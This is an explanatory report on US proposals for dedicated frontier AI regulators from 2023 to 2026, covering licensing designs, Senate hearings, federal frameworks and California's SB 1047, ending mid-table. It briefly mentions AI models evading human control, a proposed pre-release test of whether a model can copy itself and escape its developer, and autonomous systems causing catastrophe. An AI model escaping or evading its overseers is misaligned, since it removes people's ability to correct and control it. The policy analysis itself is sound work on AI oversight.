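# Proposals for dedicated frontier AI regulators and their removal from US bills, 2023 to 2026

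## What a dedicated AI regulator is and what it could be empowered to do

A dedicated AI regulator is a public body, or a named office within one, whose main task is to oversee the developers of the most capable AI models. US lawmakers, AI companies and campaigners have repeatedly proposed such bodies since 2023, in Congress and in the states. Most proposals stalled, or their sponsors withdrew them or removed the regulator from the bill. California instead required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to existing agencies. New York set up an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

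### Frontier models and their developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangers the paper describes include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the safety practices the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

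Many AI rules depend on where people use a system, such as in policing or a power plant. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this misses part of the danger. New capabilities can appear without warning, during training or after release, so a developer may not know what it has built. Determined users can sometimes get around safeguards against misuse. Models also spread quickly. Within a week of Meta's restricted release of its LLaMa model to researchers in 2023, users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. Cost is another reason to focus on developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one.

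Statutes need a more precise test than "could be dangerous," so legislators chose computing power. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the final text. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the computing threshold but replaced cost with revenue. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York uses the same two figures in bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). California's legislators explained the choice in SB 53's opening findings, saying they wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening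 smaller companies behind the frontier.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, though. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that better algorithms can draw similar capabilities from smaller models, so a fixed threshold may soon be out of date. They also question how much the language models of 2023 added to the bioweapons risk that libraries and the internet already posed. California's legislators partly conceded the point about size, acknowledging in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

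### Legal form, funding and control

Proposals for a regulator differ on its legal form, its powers, its funding, and who appoints and removes its heads.

The most separate form is a commission with its own members and staff and no department above it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative (a law that voters rather than legislators would pass) to create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. A division has its own name and tasks but sits within a larger department. SB 1047 began with this form, and an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. New York chose an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises companies, and the office reports to the department's superintendent. Legislators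 can also assign the work to an existing agency without creating a new unit, as California did when it sent incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services.

A regulator's funding can come from the state's general budget, where it competes with other state spending, or from the companies it regulates, through registration fees or assessments, which are charges that cover the regulator's costs. New York's department will divide the cost of running its AI law among large developers in proportionate shares. The California initiative combines registration fees with annual assessments of up to 0.5 percent of a company's revenue in the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. An industry-funded regulator may still need public money at the start, and the initiative would let the State Controller advance up to $10 million from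 the general budget, which the commission would repay with interest.

Control over appointments determines how far a regulator can act against the wishes of elected officials. SB 1047, in AGORA's text, proposed a compromise. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members of its Board of Frontier Models, subject to state Senate confirmation, and the speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated and from taking instructions from anyone. But it also let whoever appointed a member dismiss that member at will, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on instructions.

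Congress long protected the members of some commissions by letting the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the ruling covers every multi-member agency that exercises executive power. On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately and let one of its governors stay in office while her case continued. Congress can still create an AI commission, but the president could probably remove its members at will. The ruling concerns federal officers, so it does not settle how a state may protect its own commissioners.

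### The ladder of powers

A regulator's powers can range from keeping a mailbox for reports to stopping a model. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows.

| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| Receive reports | Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services takes in developers' reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. |
| Publish findings | New York's law makes the DFS office publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements with it. |
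| Issue guidance | Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have given developers yearly advice on preventing unreasonable risks. |
| Make binding rules | New York's law lets the DFS office add reporting requirements by regulation. |
| Accredit auditors | The commission in the California initiative would certify independent evaluators. |
| Impose penalties | New York's law lets the DFS office fine a large developer $1,000 for each day without a required filing. |
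| License or block a model | The commission in the California initiative could, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities. |

The order of these powers is approximate. A fine of $1,000 a day is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, while the power to write rules can change what that company has to do. Lawmakers also often divide the powers between bodies. In New York, the attorney general must bring a civil action to obtain the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

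Rulemaking power is the authority a statute gives an agency to issue binding regulations after the law has passed. Guidance is official advice that developers need not follow, though a court or an auditor may take it into account. SB 1047's final text provided for both. The Government Operations Agency was to issue regulations every year that updated the computing threshold and set audit requirements. But the agency could issue only guidance on the central question of how to keep a model from causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and developers had to "consider" that guidance. The board had to approve both the regulations and the guidance.

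If a law gives no agency the power to make rules, only the legislature can change its requirements later. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, including the computing threshold, but can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill gave the attorney general some power to issue regulations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among the changes the bill's backers made to address opposition.

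### Disclosure duties and licensing

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or file information, but not to get approval before going ahead. SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. No official decides whether the plan is good enough before the model is released, but a developer that breaks its own published plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

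Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model until a regulator gives permission. Guha and colleagues describe a license as authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and contrast it with registration, which is closer to a formality. They add that the distinction is often unclear. New York's law has features of both. It resembles licensing in that no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. But the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and the law sets no safety test that a developer must pass before the office accepts it.

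Anderljung and colleagues argue for licensing because it lets a regulator act before a company breaks a rule, while penalties come only afterward. Regulators of aviation, power generation, drugs and banking already use licenses this way. An AI regulator could require permission before a model is released, as with a new medicine, or before it is trained, as with the special certificate that US law requires for experimental aircraft. Their argument for the earlier stage is that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally. Even so, they would reserve licensing for activities that risk large-scale harm and that other methods cannot handle. In 2023 they thought that licensing the AI systems of the day might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

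The main objections to licensing concern standards and competition. A regulator needs an agreed test of whether a model is safe enough before it can grant or refuse a license, and Guha and colleagues found no technical consensus on one. They also warn that licensing may favor the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

One weakness of disclosure rules is that someone must check the filings. Guha and colleagues cite the US system for registering clinical trials, where one study found that almost 55 percent of the trials it sampled breached federal reporting requirements. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials were reluctant to impose them. Compliance with an AI disclosure rule could also be poor if the body that receives the reports lacks the staff or the will to pursue missing ones.

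### New bodies and strong powers

Whether to create a new body and how much power to give it are separate decisions. A legislature could let an agency that already licenses banks or medicines license AI models too, or it could create a new office that does little more than collect reports. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether a new or an existing agency should enforce safety standards. Guha and colleagues, who analyze licensing at length, advise against creating an AI "super-agency."

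A demanding AI law can be assigned to an existing agency. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management agency as the responsible body. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York has a new office but does not require such audits. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order bars any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

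In practice, the two decisions still affect each other. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the essay by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing may need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to establish. Reading an incident report takes less expertise than judging whether a model is safe to release. Anderljung and colleagues write that a regulator without enough expertise comes to depend on the companies it oversees, which raises the risk of capture, where an agency serves its industry rather than the public.

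### How a bill changes before it becomes law

A bill in a US legislature goes first to committees, small groups of legislators that each handle a subject. Committees hear from supporters and opponents and can amend the bill, including the design of any regulator it proposes, before the full chamber votes. In 2024, for example, a California State Assembly committee considered amendments to SB 1047 that put the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division under a board.

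Bills that cost public money also go to an appropriations committee, which weighs the expense. These include bills that create a new office, because the office needs staff. In California, the committee places costly bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together at a later hearing, where it can pass, amend or hold each bill. Holding a bill usually kills it. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the state Senate's committee voted 7–0 on May 6, 2024 to place SB 1047 on the file, with a hearing set for May 16.

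Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote but seldom do. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The process in Congress is much the same, with the president signing or vetoing bills. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses.

A governor can also use the threat of a veto to bargain. In New York, governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon pass a "chapter amendment," a second law that revises the first. Governor Kathy Hochul did so in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed the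 agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. Her December memorandum, quoted in the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists a new office to receive developers' reports among the agreed terms.

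## Federal proposals for an AI licensing agency, 2023 and 2024

The US debate over a dedicated AI regulator began in Congress with a focus on licensing. Between May 2023 and December 2024, senators and an advocacy group proposed six designs for a body that would oversee AI developers or the online platforms that use AI. None of them reached a vote.

### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

About six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on how to oversee AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The news site Tech Policy Press published the session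 as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's first was a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts, not just the company or the agency, to check whether a model met the standards.

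Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest test was how much computing power went into a model, with a threshold that regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a test based on what a model can do, such as influence people's behavior or beliefs, or help create new biological agents. Less capable models would be exempt, to leave room for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not require a licensing agency, but that one would be needed as the field progressed toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. He was therefore asking Congress to license OpenAI's future products, not GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

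Marcus wanted a review modeled on the one used by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines medicines before companies can sell them. Before offering a system to 100 million people, a developer would have to make a "safety case," persuading outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus thought this probably needed a cabinet-level organization, because there were many risks, the technology changed quickly, and someone had to coordinate the agencies that already dealt with parts of it. Developers could still do research, or release a system to a million or ten million people, without such a review. These limited releases might expose problems while they were still small.

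Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM favored "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country should have an AI agency, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." Mainly, she did not want to slow down action on present harms when existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono doubted that rules for uses could work for a general tool, since the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud.

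The disagreement was only partial. Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Later in the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble monitoring agency alongside existing regulators, and she said "absolutely." She then again urged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

### Microsoft's blueprint

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's licensing proposal. *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint by the company's president, Brad Smith, called for a new regulator to carry it out. Smith divided AI into layers and proposed different rules for each. Applications, such as a bank's system for judging mortgage requests, would remain under existing laws and agencies, and the agencies would hire AI experts. The most capable models and the datacenters that train and run them would need licenses.

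To get a license for a model, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. Monitoring would continue after release. Datacenter operators would have to meet security standards and might report unusually large uses of computing power, which would help the regulator find unlicensed training. Smith borrowed this idea from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. He also wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, to run only in licensed datacenters, whose operators could step in if other controls failed.

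Smith's blueprint combined the two positions from the hearing, IBM's on applications and Altman's on frontier models. He agreed that computing power was an imperfect threshold, and proposed starting with it and moving quickly to one based on capabilities.

Microsoft had a commercial stake in the design. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (CNN, 2023) and had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. Both companies would have needed licenses, but few others were as well prepared to qualify. Smith answered that operators of any size could seek a datacenter license, and that a developer could build its own datacenter if it met the standards.

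### The case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued much more fully for regulating frontier models. Two of the paper's six lead writers worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, although according to a note on the title page, authorship implies no endorsement by their employers. The paper names three problems that make frontier models harder to regulate than most software.

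The authors call the first of these the "unexpected capabilities problem." A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it on specialized data, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it. Models therefore need testing both before and after release.

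The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards cannot reliably stop misuse, partly because many requests are harmful only in some contexts. A company may want persuasive text for internal communications, while a propagandist may want it for disinformation. The "proliferation problem" is that capabilities spread through open release, theft or imitation. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original, but the spread of models is still one reason "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for oversight to begin during development.

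The paper derives three jobs for government from these problems. The first is to set safety standards, which barely existed in 2023, by bringing together developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives. The second is to find out what developers are doing, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is to make companies comply. For this the paper describes increasingly strict tools, starting with voluntary certification, then an authority that can publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market, and finally licensing. A license to develop models could require a company to protect them from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

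The standards would link the risks found in testing to the terms of release. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment left notable doubt, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses could go to vetted customers or carry limits on its use. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would not release the model and might delete it.

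The authors wanted to reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities. They also wanted governments to invest in better tests first, because rules written too early could lock in poor standards. They warned that licenses could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that officials could block models for narrow political ends. Strict rules might also push developers abroad, although a law covering every model offered in a country would reduce the incentive to leave. The plan depends on frontier models remaining expensive to train. If millions of people could train one, governments might have to focus on dangerous uses instead.

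### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a one-page framework for an AI law. The first of its five parts would create a licensing system under an "independent oversight body."

Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. The senators' example of a general-purpose model was GPT-4, which had been on the market for six months, so their proposal went further than Altman's, which was to license only future systems. Their example of a high-risk situation was facial recognition, which IBM's approach would also have regulated, though without a new agency.

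To qualify for a license, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. It would also have to register information about its models. The oversight body could audit license applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body would run a public database of models and incidents and report on AI's economic effects, such as changes in employment. To limit regulatory capture, its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, including rules on moving between the body and the companies it oversees.

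Alongside licensing, the framework would let people sue AI companies for harm and clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. This part of the framework came from Hawley's questions in May.

The framework left much of the agency's design open. It did not specify who would appoint the agency's leaders, how Congress would fund it, or how long it could take to review an application. It also set no computing threshold and did not explain what would happen to models already in use. Groups that favored regulation noticed the gaps. Georgetown University's CSET, a research center on technology and security, wrote that licensing would require lawmakers to define the key terms. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, asked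 for specific criteria for high-risk systems, which the agency could adjust as it learned more.

Microsoft welcomed many of the framework's principles. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith hoped the senators would also make room for AI's opportunities, especially its use to improve public services.

### Other designs for a federal body

Some senators had first proposed regulators for online platforms. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, told the May hearing that he and Senator Michael Bennet had introduced bills for a digital commission the year before and would try again. He compared it to the commissions Congress had created to regulate railroads and Wall Street. Graham joined Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a separate commission bill in July 2023. Both bills covered AI mainly through the companies that run large platforms, so their main target was not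 developers that sold access to dangerous models but ran no platform.

| Proposal | Oversight body | Main target | Main power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet–Welch Digital Platform Commission Act, May 2023 | New five-member commission | Digital platforms, including some AI services | Make rules for platforms | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Warren–Graham Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, July 2023 | New commission | Large online platforms | License the dominant platforms | Lapsed in January 2025 |
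| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Independent oversight body | General-purpose models like GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses | License and audit developers | Its licensing plan did not become a bill in that Congress |
| Romney and colleagues' framework, April 2024 | Four options, from a coordinating body to a new agency | Future models above 10²⁶ operations | License each model's release | Led to the December 2024 bill |
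| Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024 | New federal administration for frontier AI | Advanced AI, sorted by level of concern | Grant or refuse permits | No member of Congress introduced it |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | New office in the Department of Commerce | Advanced AI models | Work with industry to guard models against misuse | Lapsed in January 2025 |

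Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the most detailed of the senators' plans for frontier models, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and required regular reviews of that figure. To be covered, a model above the threshold would also have to be general-purpose or intended for work in one of the four fields.

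Oversight would cover computing hardware, model development and release. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would notify the oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Before release, the body would evaluate the model and decide on a license. Low-risk models could be licensed for open release, while riskier models might be restricted to vetted customers or released to the public with limits on their use. The body could judge only whether the safeguards against the four dangers were sufficient, so it could not refuse a license over bias, job losses or privacy.

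The four senators offered Congress four options, only one of which was a new agency. Congress could give the work to a committee of existing agencies, modeled on the one that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It could also choose the Department of Commerce, which includes the federal standards institute and the bureau that controls exports, or the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and handles nuclear secrets. The senators' argument for the last option, a new agency, was that the risks did not fit neatly within any existing agency's field. Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted the staff to include AI scientists, engineers and specialists in the four dangers.

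The bill that followed in December would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. This was a compromise between the April options, since it would have put a new office in an existing department. The sponsors also added radiological threats to the list of dangers.

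### Objections and replies

At the May hearing, Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps, for example over misinformation produced in bulk. The framework that Hawley later signed included both lawsuits and a licensing body, and its conflict-of-interest rules partly addressed his objection.

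Marcus described another kind of capture, in which rules look strict but do little except keep out small competitors that cannot afford to comply. This was a greater concern because two of the companies calling for licensing, OpenAI and Microsoft, were among the leaders. Just before Marcus spoke, Altman had said that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, not on smaller companies. He also saw an advantage in having few frontier developers, because a regulator could watch them more closely. But a threshold protects small companies only while they stay below it. A start-up that wanted to compete with the leaders would need a license just when it was spending heavily on its first large model.

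Some remedies for capture can be built into an agency's design. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, regular rotation of staff, and a role for many interest groups in writing rules. They also propose subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Most of these measures cost money, but Blumenthal told the hearing that an agency would need scientific expertise as well. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but if they lacked that expertise, the companies would "run circles around 'em." His framework did not say how the oversight body would pay for or recruit such experts.

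Open models pose a harder problem than small companies do. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Romney framework's tiered licenses would have allowed open release when the risk was low. Anderljung and colleagues likewise call open models an important public good, but suggest holding back the most dangerous until developers can show that release is safe. They also point out that someone could get around any computing threshold by downloading an open model just below it and training the model further. Light requirements on open models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold would close this loophole, but they would also regulate some of the projects that the threshold is meant to exempt.

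The proposals were also weak on what would trigger a license. Terms such as "sophisticated" and "high-risk" in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have left companies unsure whether they needed one. A computing threshold is clearer, and a developer can check it before training starts, but it measures danger only indirectly. People could also misread the reach of a proposal that included a number. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gave ChatGPT and Claude 3 as examples of frontier models when describing the Romney framework, which would have applied only to more advanced future models. A regulator's list of dangerous capabilities would track the risk more closely, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that officials might lengthen the list over time, and suggest that Congress specify the factors they must consider.

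The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, welcomed the Romney framework but objected that it dealt only with misuse. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that highly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. Widening the license test to cover this risk would have made it harder to apply, because tests of whether people can control a model were even less developed than tests of what it can do.

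The last major objection was that a single AI agency was the wrong structure. On the day Microsoft published its blueprint, IBM argued in an op-ed that every existing federal agency should regulate AI in its own field, because each understood the industries it oversaw. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google similarly opposed a "Department of AI" and recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the federal standards institute would advise the regulators of banking, medicine and other fields. Experts in each field would judge the AI used there, and Congress would not have to create anything new.

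Supporters of an agency replied that some risks arise before a model is used in any particular field. A bank regulator can examine a lending system, but it has no reason to check whether the model behind it can also help someone make a weapon. Booker compared AI to cars, which several federal agencies regulate, including one for emissions and another for safety. The comparison suggests that Congress could use both sector regulators and a specialized body, as Microsoft's blueprint had already proposed.

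### What became of the proposals

Little of this criticism concerned the text of a bill. Blumenthal and Hawley had published principles, and CSET noted at the time that news reports expected a bill to follow. Blumenthal promised more hearings to "build a coalition of support for legislation," according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. The senators did not introduce their licensing plan as a bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and their 2025 bill on AI risk proposed a testing program in the Department of Energy instead.

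Romney's group moved even more slowly, taking eight months to turn its April framework into a bill. A letter to colleagues described the framework as an attempt to start a dialogue, and the senators asked for responses (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They introduced the bill on December 19, 2024 (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2024). It lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate at the same time.

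Committees had more than a year to act on the two platform commission bills but did not. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had no sponsor. Congress never amended or voted on any of the six designs, so the record does not show which features of an agency its members would have accepted.

### OpenAI's later position

Altman later opposed the kind of approval he had proposed. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, he said requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the US lead in the technology. In 2023 he had also warned that badly designed rules could slow American companies and let China move ahead, but he treated this as a risk to manage within a licensing system. He had justified licensing by the power of future models, so the progress of the following two years does not by itself explain the change.

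By June 2026 the emphasis had moved to federal standards without licenses. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, analyzed a blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published the same week Altman met with congressional leaders. The blueprint called for Congress to write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then pre-empt (displace) state law. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The center would become the government's leading evaluator and measure how far AI was speeding up its own development.

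The White House issued its executive order on voluntary review the day before the blueprint came out. Even under a voluntary system, companies faced government pressure over their models. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's technology, and were willing to use them when a company did not cooperate or did something they considered too risky. OpenAI and Anthropic went through different processes within weeks of each other, and the government published no standard for either. A licensing law could at least have required officials to state their criteria, although Anderljung and colleagues had warned that a licensing agency might also abuse its power.

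## The Frontier Model Division and its board as first drafted in California's SB 1047

Congress never voted on any of the federal proposals, but in May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, which would have created the Frontier Model Division. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

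### The division's duties

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), put the division in the state's Department of Technology. That department approves and oversees the state government's own technology projects, so regulating private companies would have been largely new work for it. The division's main duties were to:

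- receive developers' safety protocols (written plans for managing a model's risks) and reports of safety incidents
- review the certifications in which developers declared each year that they had complied with the law, and publish a summary of its findings
- publish the incident reports in anonymous form
- issue guidance, standards and best practices
- accredit outside auditors, whom developers could choose to hire
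- advise the attorney general on possible violations
- charge fees to cover its costs

The division would also have described the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency, and the orders a governor could then give. It would have drafted model jury instructions to help judges explain to jurors how to assess a developer's precautions. The state's Judicial Council could have adopted these or ignored them. By June the bill no longer included three smaller duties: hosting confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices, helping legislators with AI bills, and monitoring the market for AI models.

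The division's guidance would, in effect, have been binding. Before training a model above the bill's threshold, a developer had to "implement all covered guidance," which included the division's. Its safety protocol also had to meet any further criteria the division set. A developer could avoid these duties by making a "positive safety determination," its own finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had dangerous capabilities. But it had to apply the same guidance to make that finding.

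"Covered guidance" also included industry best practices. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, which was critical of the bill, objected that experts still disagreed about best practices in AI safety and that outsiders did not know what practices the leading companies followed.

### Fees and costs

Wiener's bill would have funded the division through fees paid by developers, including one for each certification. The division could have collected no more than its reasonable costs. The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the division could have spent only after the Legislature appropriated the money.

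The division could also collect fees only if a developer had a model covered by the bill. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power required for coverage. The division might have had to write guidance before any developer owed it a fee, and the bill neither appropriated start-up money nor set a budget.

The appropriations committees of both chambers examined the bill's cost and put the bill on the suspense file. BillSponsor's history of the bill, *California Senate Bill 1047*, dates the Senate committee's analyses to May 3 and May 16 and the Assembly committee's to August 5.

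Hyperdimensional reported that the Senate committee's analysis also listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's largest expenses. This is likely because a false certification would have been perjury. The state would have faced that cost even if developers had sent their certifications to an existing agency instead of the division.

The state had a budget deficit when the committees announced their decisions in August. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate committee, said its members had to look for less expensive bills and had often proposed amendments to reduce costs, according to CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024). SB 1047 was by then before the Assembly's committee, which faced the same deficit.

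### The Senate vote

The bill met little resistance in the Senate. Wiener described it at an April hearing as "pro safety" and "pro innovation," according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Three committees approved it with no votes against. On May 21 the full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *Votes* shows that seven senators did not vote. The bill still placed the division within the Department of Technology, according to Tech Policy Press's summary.

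Senators never voted on the division separately, so the result shows only that few of them thought it a reason to reject the bill. The industry groups that opposed SB 1047 also focused on other issues. In a May 8 letter, a coalition of them told the appropriations committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (SIIA, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose*, 2024). In June the California Chamber of Commerce criticized the bill's vague requirements, its harsh penalties and its focus on the technology rather than on high-risk uses. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

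Hyperdimensional criticized the division itself, arguing that it could expand its own reach. The version the Senate passed required the division to issue guidance by July 2026 that would help determine which models the law covered. Under that version, a model could also qualify by performing as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, a test more open to interpretation than a numerical threshold. Wiener's amendments of June 5 removed the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows.

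### The June amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made larger changes to the division. It approved the bill 8–0 on June 18 with amendments that the Assembly adopted two days later. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the reasons for the changes. The Assembly amended the bill again on July 3, after its judiciary committee approved it 9–1.

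| Feature | February 7 | June 20 | July 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division's location | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency (GovOps) | GovOps |
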